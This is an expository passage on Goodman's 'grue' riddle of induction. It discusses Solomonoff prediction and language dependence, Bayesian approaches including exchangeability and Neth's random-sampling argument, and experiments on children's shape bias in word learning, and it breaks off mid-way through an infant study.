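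To apply this to emeralds, write 0 for a green one and 1 for a blue one, and suppose that *t* falls between the tenth emerald and the eleventh. "All green" is then an endless row of zeros, and "all grue" is ten zeros followed by ones. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, compares programs for these two sequences in the language Python. A loop of two lines prints zeros for ever, but a program for the second sequence also has to count to ten. (The coding is already a choice. Someone who wrote 0 for "grue" and 1 for "bleen" would get the opposite result. Neth sets this problem aside because the choice of programming language raises a more direct one.)

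The main reason for hoping that the choice of language does not matter is the *invariance theorem*. For any two universal languages *U* and *V*, there is a number *c* such that, for every sequence *x*,

$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \leq c$$

The proof uses an interpreter, a program written in *U* that reads programs written in *V* and runs them. Such a program exists because *U* is universal. Putting the interpreter in front of the shortest *V* program for *x* gives a *U* program for *x*, so $K_U(x)$ exceeds $K_V(x)$ by at most the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, and *c* is the length of the longer of the two interpreters, which does not depend on *x*.

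A grue speaker can use a language *G* that is identical to *U* except that it exchanges 0 and 1 in everything it prints from the eleventh digit onward. *G* is universal too, since a programmer who does not want the exchange can write a program that undoes it. Suppose that in *U* the shortest program for "all green" has 100 bits and the shortest for "all grue" has 150. The program that prints one sequence in *U* prints the other in *G*, so the lengths change places:

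| Hypothesis | Shortest program in *U* | Shortest program in *G* |
|---|---|---|
| All green | 100 bits | 150 bits |
| All grue | 150 bits | 100 bits |

An interpreter between these languages only has to reverse digits after the tenth, which might take 60 bits. This is negligible for a long and complicated record. If the record has a million digits, its compressed lengths in the two languages differ by at most 0.00006 bits per digit, and this limit shrinks towards zero as the record grows. But the lengths in the table do not grow with the number of emeralds. The two hypotheses differ by 50 bits, so the 60 bits for the interpreter could change which one is shorter.

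A larger gap does not help either, because one can choose a language with a larger constant. Suppose the shortest program in *U* for some hypothesis, however contrived, has 10,000 bits. One can design a language in which the single digit 1 is a command to print that hypothesis's predictions, and every ordinary *U* program has a 0 in front. In this language the contrived hypothesis takes one bit, and "all green" takes 101. The invariance theorem still holds, with a constant of about 10,000. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that the result depends on the order of the choices. The average complexities per digit converge if someone fixes two languages and then collects more and more data, but the difference can be "literally anything" if someone fixes the data and then chooses the languages.

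### Solomonoff's universal prior

Solomonoff wanted more than a measure of complexity. He was continuing Carnap's search for a logical measure of how far evidence supports a prediction, but with a universal computer in place of Carnap's simple languages. In 1964 he proposed a prior that gives a higher probability to sequences with shorter programs. In a later formulation, the prior of a finite sequence *x* is

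$$\lambda_U(x) = \sum_{p} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where *p* ranges over the programs that make the machine print something beginning with *x* (leaving out programs that merely add digits to a shorter one that already does so), and $\ell(p)$ is the length of *p* in bits. This is the probability that the machine would print *x* first if someone chose its program by tossing a fair coin for each digit. The probability that the next digit is 0 is then $\lambda_U(x0)/\lambda_U(x)$, apart from a correction for programs that stop printing.

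Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, says this prior solves the old problem of choosing prior probabilities. The evidence is a convergence theorem. If some computable process generates the data, the predictions approach the true probabilities with probability 1, whichever universal machine one starts from.

For emeralds, however, the choice of machine determines the prediction. In *U*, the shortest program for "all green" adds $2^{50}$ (about a million billion) times as much to the prior as the shortest program for "all grue". In *G*, the same factor favours "all grue". If a user of *U* who has seen ten green emeralds gives a probability of 0.95 to the eleventh being green, a user of *G* who has seen the same emeralds gives 0.95 to it being blue.

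If the later emeralds turn out to be green, the user of *G* will eventually predict green too. The constant also limits how much worse the user of *G* can do in the meantime. The user of *U* can give at most 60 new green emeralds twice the probability that the user of *G* gives them, because each one puts the user of *G* another bit behind. But another version of *G* reverses its digits only from the thousandth emerald onward, and nothing observed before then counts against it. So at every stage there are universal machines whose users still predict blue. Neth concludes that the convergence theorem provides no argument for expecting green rather than grue after any finite number of emeralds. Goodman was asking about this case, since people only ever have finitely many.

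Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, examined a more ambitious use of the theory, which is to justify Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses. According to the argument, Solomonoff's predictors favour simple sequences and are reliable in nearly every case, so favouring simplicity leads to the truth.

Sterkenburg's objection relies on a theorem that Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Hutter proved in 2013. A hypothesis is *effective* if some program can approach its probabilities from below. The theorem shows that Solomonoff's predictors are exactly the Bayesian predictors that give some prior weight to every effective hypothesis and none to any other, provided that the weights are effective too. Choosing a universal machine is therefore the same as choosing a Bayesian prior. If a hypothesis is true, any Bayesian who gives it some prior weight will,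 with probability 1, come to predict well. The reliability of Solomonoff's predictors follows from this, without any appeal to simplicity. In the 2026 chapter Sterkenburg adds that one can define the same class of predictors without giving shorter programs a higher probability, which makes it doubtful that the preference for short programs contributes to their reliability.

The universal prior's guarantee comes from including every effective hypothesis, and "all grue" is one of them. The guarantee doesn't determine how much weight "all grue" gets, which depends on the machine. Carnap was in much the same position when adding a predicate to his language changed his degrees of confirmation, and he later replaced his single measure with a range of them. Like Carnap, Solomonoff changed his position. Sterkenburg quotes him as saying in 2009 that he had long considered the dependence on a machine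 "a serious flaw" and had looked for an objective choice of machine. In the end he accepted the choice as a way of putting prior information into the theory.

### The problem of computing the prior

A defender can still say that differences due to the choice of machine are temporary. Neth argues that this defence conflicts with how defenders answer another objection, that no program can compute any of Solomonoff's priors. They answer that people can use computable approximations, for example by stopping the search for short programs after a fixed time. But these approximations need not converge with one another.

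The reason goes back to an argument that Putnam published against Carnap in 1963. For any computable prior, there is a computable sequence that a person using the prior will never learn to predict. The sequence begins with 0. Each later digit is 0 if the prior gives 1 a probability of at least a half, given the digits before it, and is 1 otherwise. The sequence is computable because the prior is. After the first digit, the prior never gives the next digit a probability above a half, so it gives the whole sequence a probability of zero. If the prior treats every digit as the toss of a fair coin, the sequence is 0000…, or "all green".

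Every computable prior therefore rules out some computable pattern, and different priors can rule out different ones. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved in 2018 that if one prior gives some probability to something that another rules out, the first also gives some probability to shared evidence driving the two towards complete disagreement. Neth applies this result to approximations based on a "natural" machine and a "gruesome" one, and concludes that the difference between them may never disappear. One could require all acceptable approximations to rule out the same patterns, but that would mean giving up on learning every computable pattern.

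Neth doubts that any physical reasoner can have an uncomputable prior, which counts against the possible objection that the approximations are only tools for calculating and a person's real prior is still one of Solomonoff's. Sterkenburg adds that for any computable prediction method, some choice of universal machine and resource limit makes it count as an approximation to Solomonoff's. The advice to approximate the ideal therefore rules out no computable method, and anyone who wants to exclude "gruesome" methods needs a separate reason to prefer one machine.

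### Anchoring the language

One way to find such a reason is to look for a machine that is natural in itself. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to define a version of Solomonoff's probabilities that does not depend on the machine, but concluded that neither his approach nor any similar one could remove the dependence completely.

Samuel Rathmanner and Hutter suggest a more practical remedy in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011). They accept that for a short sequence and any finite continuation, one can choose a machine that predicts the continuation. They recommend lengthening the sequence by putting existing knowledge, perhaps the whole of science, in front of the data. This works against any machine chosen beforehand. But adding knowledge only means that a machine like *G* has to start reversing digits later. If *t* is still in the future, all existing knowledge comes from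 before *t*, so a version of *G* that starts reversing digits at *t* will treat that knowledge exactly as *U* does, and then predict blue wherever *U* predicts green.

Scorzato tries to use measurement to make simplicity independent of language. A scientific model, he says, has to list the quantities it assumes people can measure directly, and how precisely. Two formulations of a model are equivalent only if they are logically equivalent and allow the same measurements with the same precision. In his example, basing units of length on his own foot would leave the laws of physics the same but make measurements much less accurate, so the result would be a different model. The complexity of a model is then the length of its assumptions in the shortest equivalent formulation in any language.

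The argument now depends on what counts as a direct measurement. Scorzato requires the result to be a central value with a *convex* (gap-free) margin of error. A single thermometer reading can mean 20 degrees, give or take one, but not "either about 20 or about 30". Convexity is also Gärdenfors's condition on natural properties, but Scorzato applies it only to measurable quantities and to the small region that a single measurement covers. The requirement is meant to exclude "Ξ = 0", because an ordinary margin of error may have gaps once it is converted into values of Ξ.

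The test on grue uses an emerald that someone first examines very close to *t*. Suppose its hue is 180°, give or take 5°, and the clock is not accurate enough to show whether the examination came just before or just after *t*. On the hue\* scale, where green and blue change places for things not examined before *t*, the emerald is either near 180° or near 270° and certainly not in between, so the margin of error splits in two. A grue speaker could report a single margin from 175° to 275°, which loses precision, or choose one of the two values and claim more precision than the instruments have. Either way, the grue model is no longer empirically equivalent to the ordinary one.

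A similar difficulty arises long after *t*. If nobody recorded when a green emerald was first examined, its hue\* could have either value. Scorzato illustrates the problem of such missing records with a joke conspiracy theory, which says that the German city of Bielefeld does not exist and that everyone who claims to have lived there is lying. One can shorten the theory by defining "Ξ-people" as everyone except those supposed liars, and saying that Ξ-people rarely lie. But using the new word throughout social science would require every survey, on any subject, to ask people whether they had lived in Bielefeld.

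One objection is that somebody might build an instrument that measures hue\* directly. It would give an emerald examined near *t* a sharp hue\*, and the emerald's ordinary hue would split instead. Scorzato answers that people can choose which terms to treat as logically basic, but not what they can measure. An equally precise instrument near *t* would need new laws of electrodynamics and a new observable quantity. The grue model would also have to keep ordinary colour, because some things remain green after *t* even in that model. It therefore needs more symbols.

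This is convincing as a claim about existing science, and it does more than Gärdenfors's appeal to human perception because it also applies to quantities that nobody can perceive. It is less decisive as a general measure of simplicity, because it shows that nothing guarantees a gapless margin for Ξ, not that no artificially short formulation could ever have one. Also, every colour reading so far is correct both as a measurement of hue and as a measurement of hue\*, so the belief that the instruments will go on measuring hue after *t* is itself a projection. This would not trouble Scorzato. He treats what is measurable as one of a model's assumptions, which scientists test together with the rest, and he regards any demand for a guarantee of future success as a return to Hume's problem. He aims to describe the choices scientists agree on, and he invites critics to find a case that his rule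 gets wrong.

Goodman's 1946 version of "S" that singles out marble 100 instead of a date is a harder test for Scorzato than the emeralds. Measurements of this "S" do not split, because people can be sure which marble they are holding even when they are unsure of the time. Scorzato would have to rely on his other argument, that "S" is an extra quantity in a science that needs "red" anyway. That argument does not use convexity, and it depends on everyone continuing to describe things other than the marbles in ordinary colours.

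## Bayesian treatments from the 1960s to 2025

Solomonoff had hoped for one prior that everybody could share. Most Bayesian philosophers let people start with different priors and require only that their probabilities obey the rules of probability and change by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. Whether this helps with "grue" depends on which terms in Bayes' rule can differ between the hypothesis that all emeralds are green and the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue.

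### Equal likelihoods

Let *E* be the evidence that all the emeralds examined before *t* were green. This evidence was certain on either hypothesis, just as three blue marbles were certain whether the bag was all blue or rigged by the joker. Both likelihoods are therefore 1, and Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{all green} \mid E) = \frac{P(\text{all green})}{P(E)} \qquad P(\text{all grue} \mid E) = \frac{P(\text{all grue})}{P(E)}$$

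Each prior is divided by the same number, the probability of *E*, so the ratio between the two hypotheses never changes. Suppose someone starts with a probability of 0.2 for "all green", 0.01 for "all grue" and 0.4 for *E*. After seeing the emeralds, they should raise "all green" to 0.5 and "all grue" to 0.025. Both are now two and a half times as probable as before, and "all green" is still twenty times as probable as "all grue".

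In *Notes on Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, Strevens (2012) concludes that Bayesian reasoning preserves any bias for or against grue-like predicates that a person starts with.

### Sober on models and inference

Goodman held that green emeralds confirm "all emeralds are green" but not "all emeralds are grue". In the Bayesian sense they confirm both, since they raise the probability of both. In his 1994 essay *No Model, No Inference*, Sober therefore treated generalizations separately from predictions of the next emerald's colour. In each case he also distinguished how much the evidence raises a probability from how high the probability ends up.

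The evidence $E$ raises the probability of the generalization "all green" by $P(\text{all green}) \times (1/P(E) - 1)$, and the same formula holds for "all grue". The generalization with the higher prior therefore gains more probability and remains more probable than the other.

Predictions work differently, because "the next emerald is green" does not entail anything about earlier emeralds. Sober imagined an urn that someone fills with a thousand balls, taken at random from a source that is half red and half green. Someone else then takes out 250 balls, and all of them are green. The hypothesis that every ball in the urn is green is now far more probable, having risen from 1 in $2^{1000}$ to 1 in $2^{750}$. But the probability that the next ball is green is still 1/2, because each ball got into the urn independently of the others. (Sober has each ball put back after it is drawn. That would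 in fact raise the probability to about 0.6, because a ball already known to be green can come up again. The result is exact if the balls stay out.)

Sober thought the urn also refuted Goodman's claim that only lawlike generalizations gain support from their instances. If all the balls are green, this is an accident, since a red ball dropped into the urn would stay red, yet drawing green balls still supports the generalization. Goodman could answer that the draws support it only by ruling out possible counterexamples. He required the stronger kind of support in which observed cases make unobserved ones more credible, and the draws from this urn do not provide it.

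For past emeralds to support the prediction that the next one is green, the two have to be positively correlated in the person's probabilities:

$$P(\text{next green and } E) > P(\text{next green}) \times P(E)$$

Even this does not guarantee that green is more probable than blue. If the evidence raises the probability of green from 0.1 to 0.3, and blue is the only alternative, blue still has a probability of 0.7.

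Sober held that the correlation has to come from an assumption about how emeralds get their colour, for example that they share a microstructure which determines it. Without such an assumption, he argued, nobody can say whether the emeralds seen so far have any bearing on the next one. He also doubted that anyone could justify a higher prior for "all green" by pure thought. An objective prior would require a chance process that produced the colours of emeralds, and the laws of nature were not drawn at random. A subjective prior only reflects what somebody finds plausible.

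*A Phenomenological Approach to the Bayesian Grue Problem* takes a position between these alternatives. It holds that priors are degrees of belief, but that there may be a true norm about which degrees people ought to have. The proposed norm is to project experiences instead of predicates. Emeralds have always looked the same to people, and emeralds seen after *t* would look that way only if they were green. But a grue speaker can invent a word that covers experiences of green before *t* and of blue afterwards, so the norm has to specify which similarities between experiences count.

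Sober thought that a reason to prefer "green" could not rest on past experience and logic alone. He compared looking for such a reason to asking which types of butter can cut a diamond. He rejected entrenchment because a record of past projections contains only facts about the past. This seems right, but his own assumption about microstructure also needs support, as Boyd's mechanisms did.

### Fitelson on evidence and background knowledge

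In 2008 the philosopher Branden Fitelson questioned whether Goodman's argument threatens a Bayesian theory of confirmation at all. He compared the argument with an old complaint about classical logic. Any conclusion follows classically from contradictory premises, yet someone who discovers a contradiction in their beliefs should not go on to believe everything. Defenders of classical logic reply that it is a theory of what follows from what, not of what to believe, so the complaint needs a further principle to connect the two.

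Goodman's argument also needs a principle linking confirmation to reasons for belief. Green emeralds may formally confirm "all emeralds are grue", but concluding that they give anybody a reason to believe it requires a further step. *In Banff* (2007), a blog report of one of Fitelson's talks, identifies the principle behind this step as the *requirement of total evidence*, which says that how strongly something supports a hypothesis for a person depends on everything that person knows.

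The example already relies on background knowledge, because "this emerald is green" and "this emerald is grue" amount to the same report only for someone who knows that the emerald was examined before *t*. But the requirement of total evidence also leads to the problem of old evidence. Once people have seen that the emeralds are green, they know *E*, so $P(E) = 1$. Bayes' rule then gives $P(H \mid E) = P(H)$ for every hypothesis, so *E* no longer supports any of them, including "all emeralds are green". Bayesians therefore have to change the requirement whatever they think about "grue", and without it Goodman's conclusion about reasonable belief does not follow.

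Fitelson's *Logical Foundations of Evidential Support* proposed a different connection. It treated confirmation as a relation between evidence, a hypothesis and a probability model. In the usual model of a shuffled pack, learning that a card is a ten or a jack raises the probability that it is a face card from 3/13 to 1/2. This evidence supports "it is a face card" for a person who also knows that the model correctly describes how the card was drawn.

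The proposal protects inductive logic from Goodman's objection, since a model can be mathematically sound even if nobody should use it. It is less helpful to someone who wants to know what colour to expect, because they must first find the correct model. Fitelson was wary of the standard Bayesian answer, which assigns a low prior to "all grue", because he thought this might look like mere "prejudice" written into the mathematics.

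### Why indifference does not settle the priors

Giving every possibility the same probability is not enough to avoid prejudice, as Putnam's remark about "length" and "length squared" shows. Suppose someone knows only that a rod is between 0 and 1 metre long. If they treat all lengths as equally likely, the probability that the rod is shorter than half a metre is 0.5. But they know just as little about the square of its length, which also lies between 0 and 1. The rod is shorter than half a metre exactly when the square is below 0.25, so if they treat all values of the square as equally likely, that probability becomes 0.25.

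Bradley's example of two emeralds raised the same difficulty, because giving equal probability to each possible number of green emeralds led to the opposite prediction from giving equal probability to each possible number of grue ones. In *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, Huemer proposed his rule of assigning equal probabilities to the most basic explanations as a partial solution to such conflicts.

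### Exchangeability

Many Bayesians start from the weaker condition that a person's probabilities are *exchangeable* for green. This means that the probability of a sequence of colours depends only on how many emeralds in it are green, not on their order. Green-green-blue must then have the same probability as green-blue-green and blue-green-green, but not necessarily the same as green-green-green. Exchangeability also does not require different numbers of green emeralds to be equally probable.

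The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that if someone's probabilities are exchangeable over a sequence that could go on for ever, they reason exactly as if the outcomes were tosses of a single coin whose bias they do not know. Skyrms (2014), in *Grades of Inductive Skepticism*, explains that they must be certain that the proportion of green emeralds will settle down in the long run and that their own predictions will approach it. In this sense, Skyrms says, they cannot be sceptics about induction. If they also begin by treating all possible biases as equally likely, then after a hundred green emeralds in a row they will assign a probability of 101/102 to the next one being green.

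But somebody could just as well have probabilities that are exchangeable for grue. These two kinds of exchangeability conflict for anyone who wants to learn from experience. Three emeralds are enough to show this, with *t* falling after the second:

1. If the person is exchangeable for green, every pair of emeralds has the same probability, *m*, of matching in colour.
2. If the person is also exchangeable for grue, every pair has the same probability of matching in the other sense, with both grue or both bleen.
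3. The first two emeralds match in this second sense exactly when they match in colour, which has probability *m*.
4. The first and third match in the second sense exactly when their colours differ, which has probability $1-m$.
5. So $m = 1-m$, and *m* is 1/2.

Similar reasoning gives each emerald a probability of 1/2 of being green, so finding one green emerald leaves the probability that another is green at 1/2. The simplest prior of this kind gives every sequence the same probability, and Carnap rejected it. Neth (2026), in *Gruesome predictions*, reports that his students named it the "Hume point". Anyone who learns from observed emeralds has to give up at least one of the two symmetries.

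In an essay published alongside Sober's in 1994, Skyrms endorsed the broad outline of Goodman's approach, on which people base present judgments of projectibility on past ones and on how past projections turned out. He thought the theory of subjective probability could make this approach precise. On his view, which outcomes count as repetitions of the same experiment is up to the person making the judgment, and two people may reasonably differ.

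In his 1992 book *Bayes or Bust?*, John Earman looked for a Bayesian sense of "projectible" that could not apply to both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". *Earman on the Projectibility of Grue* (1994) argues that he overlooked one such sense, which connects projectibility to lawlikeness as Goodman intended. But whether this would solve the riddle depends on an account of lawlikeness, which is still missing.

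Schwarz, in *The subjective Bayesian answer to the problem of induction*, accepts de Finetti's mathematics but rejects Skyrms's use of it. He adds a practical reason for having symmetrical probabilities of some kind. For a thousand ravens, each black or white, there are $2^{1000}$ possible sequences, and no creature could store a separate probability for every one. With exchangeability, a creature needs to store only a few numbers. This may explain why people expect past frequencies to continue, but it does not explain why they should use "black" and not a grue-like substitute, since the substitute would save as much memory.

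Schwarz's main objection is that some conclusions are irrational on the evidence, even for people whose probabilities are consistent. Someone who looks at all the evidence and becomes confident that the sun will explode before tomorrow has made a mistake, not just started from a different symmetry. He thinks Skyrms capitulates to the sceptic. Skyrms can reply that nobody has found a neutral standard for showing that such a person is irrational, but then the ordinary preference for "green" is only a fact about the people who have it.

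### Random emeralds

In *Random Emeralds*, Neth derives exchangeability for green from two assumptions about how people come to see emeralds. He thinks the riddle is disturbing because it seems to arise even in the best conditions for induction. Nobody would be puzzled by failing to predict the colour of an emerald offered by a shady dealer who also sells bets on its colour. Goodman's first example, drawing marbles from a bowl, suggests a fair sample.

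Suppose that someone will see *n* emeralds, one at a time, and that each is green or blue. Neth's assumptions are:

- **Random sampling.** The person gives the same probability to every order in which the emeralds could turn up.
- **Observation-independence.** In the person's probabilities, which emeralds are green is independent of the order in which they turn up. Learning all the colours would give no information about the order, and learning the order would give none about the colours.

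Neth's theorem is that anyone who makes both assumptions has probabilities that are exchangeable for green. To see why, suppose that some particular *k* of the *n* emeralds are green. Because of independence, this leaves all $n!$ orders equally probable. A given pattern of colours, such as green-blue-green, results from $k!(n-k)!$ of these orders, because the green emeralds can change places with one another without affecting the pattern, and so can the blue ones. Each pattern with *k* green emeralds therefore has the probability

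$$\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{n!} = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose *k* positions out of *n*. The answer is the same whichever *k* emeralds are green, so the patterns remain equally probable for someone who does not know which they are.

The complete list of colours must be independent of the complete order. Checking one emerald and one position at a time is not enough, because a grue-like property can pass that test. Suppose two of four emeralds are green and two are blue, and an emerald is F if it is green and comes first, or blue and comes later. At every position, an emerald has a probability of 1/2 of being F. But if exactly one of the four is F, it cannot be the first, so knowing which emeralds are F can still give information about the order.

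### The ceiling on "all grue"

If *t* falls after the first *k* emeralds, "all grue" is true in only one pattern, *k* green emeralds followed by $n-k$ blue ones. Every other arrangement of *k* green and $n-k$ blue emeralds has the same probability. The prior of "all grue" therefore cannot exceed $1/\binom{n}{k}$, and it equals this limit only if the person is certain that exactly *k* emeralds are green. "All green" has no such limit, because *n* green emeralds can come in only one pattern.

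With ten emeralds and *t* after the fifth, the ceiling is 1/252. If *t* stays after the fifth, the ceiling is 1/15,504 for twenty emeralds and 1/2,118,760 for fifty. The ceiling is higher when almost all the emeralds come before *t*. With a hundred emeralds and only the last after *t*, it is 1/100.

The probability of "all grue" has a low ceiling, which makes "all green" more probable for most people, but not for everyone. Someone could think it more than 252 times as probable that exactly five of ten emeralds are green as that all ten are. After seeing five green emeralds, they would still reasonably consider "all grue" more probable. For example, if a jeweller has told them that the box holds five green and five blue emeralds, they should expect the remaining five to be blue.

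Four emeralds, with *t* after the second, show how the prior and the evidence work together. Suppose that the five possible numbers of green emeralds, from none to four, each have a prior of 1/5. "All green" then has a prior of 1/5. Two green and two blue emeralds can come in six orders, so "all grue" gets a sixth of 1/5, or 1/30. Now the first two emeralds turn out to be green:

| Colours in order | Prior | Probability after two green emeralds |
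|---|---|---|
| Green, green, green, green ("all green") | 1/5 | 3/5 |
| Green, green, green, blue | 1/20 | 3/20 |
| Green, green, blue, green | 1/20 | 3/20 |
| Green, green, blue, blue ("all grue") | 1/30 | 1/10 |
| The other twelve sequences together | 2/3 | 0 |

The four sequences that begin with two green emeralds had a total prior probability of 1/3, so Bayes' rule triples the probability of each. "All green" therefore remains six times as probable as "all grue", as it was before anyone saw an emerald. The probability that the third emerald is green is now 3/5 + 3/20, or 3/4.

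### The mirror-image argument

A defender of "grue" can try to make the same argument in terms of grue and bleen. If the person's probabilities are exchangeable for grue, "all green" requires a special order, with all the grue emeralds turning up before all the bleen ones. The ceiling of $1/\binom{n}{k}$ then applies to "all green" instead of "all grue".

Neth replies that random sampling does not lead to exchangeability for grue. Take two emeralds, *a* and *b*, with *t* between the first and the second to turn up. Suppose someone thinks that they are both blue with probability 0.6 and both green with probability 0.4, and that either is equally likely to come first. Nothing about this conflicts with random sampling. But suppose the person learns that *a* is grue, meaning that it is either green and first or blue and second. The probability that *a* comes second is now

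$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.5}{0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.5} = 0.6$$

Learning that *a* is green would have left it at 0.5. So for this person "green" is observation-independent and "grue" is not. Exchangeability for grue would require "both green" and "both blue" to be equally probable, and random sampling gives no reason to think they are.

This does not depend on which words a person learned first. Neth's definition of random sampling mentions only the emeralds and the order in which they turn up, so a grue speaker can accept it unchanged. A grue speaker can also agree that "grue" is not independent of the order, because independence depends on probabilities, not definitions. Speaking the grue language therefore does not by itself make someone reason in the grue way.

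To get the mirror-image result, the defender must also reverse the probabilities. Suppose that *a* and *b* are both grue with probability 0.6 and both bleen with probability 0.4, whatever the order. Then learning that *a* is green raises the probability that it comes first from 0.5 to 0.6. Someone who reasons this way thinks a stone's colour is a clue to when it will be drawn, even though the draw is random, and Neth says this is almost like believing in magic.

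### What the argument still assumes

The argument relies on the belief that colour is independent of the order of observation. A defender of "grue" can deny this without inconsistency, and Neth does not claim to refute them. He thinks a solution may rely on substantive assumptions as long as they are plausible and do not depend on the choice of language. He leaves open what justifies them, and allows that believing some properties to be observation-independent may be "just how we roll". This is close to Skyrms's view, so Schwarz's complaint applies here too. It has less force because someone who expects blue emeralds now has to hold an odd belief about a random draw, not just an unfamiliar prior.

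Titelbaum's theorem suggests that some assumption of this kind was unavoidable, because any rule that favours green over blue must treat some properties differently from the start. Neth replaces a general preference for "green" with a belief about the sampling, which people already hold for other reasons.

It is less clear that actual emeralds meet his conditions. Miners don't choose stones at random from all the emeralds there will ever be, a difficulty that Warren's version of the counterfactual reply also faced. Neth gives an example in which independence fails. If green emeralds were lighter than blue ones and lay closer to the surface, people would find them first, and a run of green ones would be a poor guide to the rest. John Moreland reached a related conclusion in 1976, arguing that nobody can rule out "grue" in advance and that whether a predicate is projectible depends on the ways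 in which a particular sample is random. For real emeralds, then, people need some knowledge of geology and mining to judge that colour is unrelated to the date of discovery, and they need much the same knowledge to apply Jackson's counterfactual condition.

Exchangeability also excludes some inductions that people are right to make. With Hempel's ball-tossing machine, someone whose probabilities are exchangeable for red ignores the repeating pattern and uses only the total of thirty-two red balls in ninety-six. If they began by giving all possible totals equal probability, they give a probability of about 0.15 that the next three balls will continue the pattern of non-red, non-red, red, almost the same low figure Goodman complained of in 1946. Statisticians have weaker symmetries that can capture some such patterns, but choosing one means deciding in advance which kinds of order might matter.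 *Learning and Projectibility*, an essay in the same volume as Sober's, adds that animals in the wild rarely meet the neat symmetries that statisticians like. An animal raised among objects that stay in fixed positions can have great difficulty living where things move and change.

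## Experiments on which properties children and adults project

Some philosophers and linguists have taken Goodman's riddle as evidence about the human mind. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that people learn a concept by forming hypotheses about it and testing them. Since any set of observations fits endlessly many hypotheses, learners must already prefer some to others, and Fodor concluded that these preferences are inborn. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued similarly that the sentences a child hears fit many possible grammars, so the child needs an inborn way of ranking them.

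In his foreword to the 1983 edition of *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, Putnam denied that the riddle requires an inborn ordering. In Goodman's own theory the ordering comes from entrenchment, which changes as a community makes new projections. Fodor could reply that babies generalize before they know what their community has projected, but this early generalizing may not require much to be inborn. Putnam himself had granted in the 1960s that if people learn one grammar more easily than another, this is innate in the sense that it is a fact about human learning potential. Psychologists can investigate the open questions of how specific the inborn preferences are and how far experience can change them.

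### Extending new words by shape

A child who hears someone call a red plastic object a "cup" has to work out whether the word applies to other things of the same shape, colour or material. By the age of three, children learning English mostly choose shape, a tendency known as the *shape bias*.

In *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002) tested whether children acquire this bias by learning names. They recruited sixteen 17-month-olds, who were too young to extend names by shape consistently. Eight came to weekly play sessions for seven weeks and learned four invented names, such as "zup" and "dax". Each name applied to two objects of the same shape that differed in size, colour and texture. The other eight children had no training.

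In the eighth week, an experimenter held up one of the training objects, named it, and asked the child to find another among three new objects. One matched it in shape, one in colour and one in texture. The trained children chose the shape match 88% of the time and the untrained children 36%, close to the 33% expected by chance. A week later, the experimenter repeated the test with new names for unfamiliar objects. The trained children chose the shape match 70% of the time and the untrained children 34%. The trained children had generalized both from one zup to other zups and from four names to names in general, much as someone who empties a few bags of marbles draws a conclusion about bags in general. Parents reported that the trained children had learned about 41 new object names at home over eight weeks, compared with 14 for the untrained children. The groups did not differ in how many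 other words they learned.

A second experiment, with 24 children in three groups, examined what the training had to include. One group had the original training. Another played with the same pairs of objects but never heard names for them. The third heard the four names, but two of the names went with objects of the same colour and two with objects of the same texture, so no single property worked for all four. All three groups learned how the training objects went together. But with new names and new objects, the first group chose by shape 65% of the time, compared with 32% for the group without names and 34% for the third group. Parents in all three groups brought their children in every week, which makes it less likely that the first group's faster vocabulary growth came from extra encouragement at home.

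These are large effects, but each group had only eight children. In another training study, described in Healio's *Exposure to wider array of objects speeds word learning* (2010), 18-month-olds learned new words twice as fast if the objects sharing a name varied more in material, size and other features. More recently, Zuniga-Montanez and Krott's *Late Talkers can generalise trained labels by object shape similarities* (2024) tested shape training as a treatment, with less success, in fourteen children aged two and three who had unusually small vocabularies. After seven sessions, the children given shape training extended the trained names by shape but did not do the same with unfamiliar names, and their vocabularies grew no faster than those of children who had practised real words. The children's language difficulties may explain this, but learning to extend a few names by shape evidently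 does not always lead children to extend other names that way.

In *Examining the robustness and generalizability of the shape bias*, Abdelrahim and Frank (2024) combined the results of 71 studies. They confirmed that the bias exists, but its size varied widely between studies, and they found strong signs that journals had favoured positive results. They also found no clear change with age, which fits poorly with the idea that the bias grows as children learn more names. Most of the studies tested English-speaking children, so they provide little evidence about whether the bias is universal.

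In *The origins of the shape bias*, Jara-Ettinger, Levy and colleagues compared people in the United States with the Tsimane', an indigenous farming people of the Bolivian Amazon. They reasoned that shape is a good guide to the names of manufactured things such as cups, but a poorer guide to the names of plants, animals and materials. People who grow up with fewer manufactured things might therefore rely less on shape. Each participant saw one object, such as an arch made of blue yarn, heard an invented name for it, and chose which of three other objects had the same name.

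| Participants | Chose same shape | Chose same material | Chose same colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 US children | 60% | 33% | 7% |
| 37 Tsimane' children | 32% | 43% | 24% |
| 144 US adults | 69% | 28% | 3% |
| 39 Tsimane' adults | 46% | 21% | 33% |

The Tsimane' participants showed no significant shape bias. When the choices included an object with no matching properties, few children and only one adult picked it, which shows that the participants were not guessing.

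The comparison is imperfect because the US adults saw photographs online while everyone else saw real objects, and the Tsimane' wording may have left open whether the name was for the object or its material. FORRT's *The origins of the shape bias*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one repetition of the test on US adults, with a mixed outcome. Those adults preferred shape overall, but the result depended on which object they saw first. Still, the large difference between the two populations counts against an inborn rule that names go with shape. It is compatible with a more general inborn tendency to notice shape, colour and material, whose relative importance people then learn.

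These experiments have a standard for judging the learner, which is how other speakers use the word. English speakers apply "cup" to cups of any colour, so a child who extends it by colour has made a mistake. Other speakers can correct that mistake, but they cannot settle what colour the next emerald will be.

### Infants and boxes

Nine-month-olds know few words, if any, so their expectations are better evidence of how generalization begins. Dewar and Xu (2010), in *Induction, Overhypothesis, and the Origin of Abstract Knowledge*, adapted Goodman's bags of marbles to test them. An experimenter closed her eyes and drew four objects from each of three boxes. Objects from the same box had the same shape but different colours, for example four spheres from the first and four cubes from the second. She then drew a star from a fourth box, followed by either another star or an object of a different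 shape. Infants tend to look longer at what they do not expect, so the researchers timed their looking.

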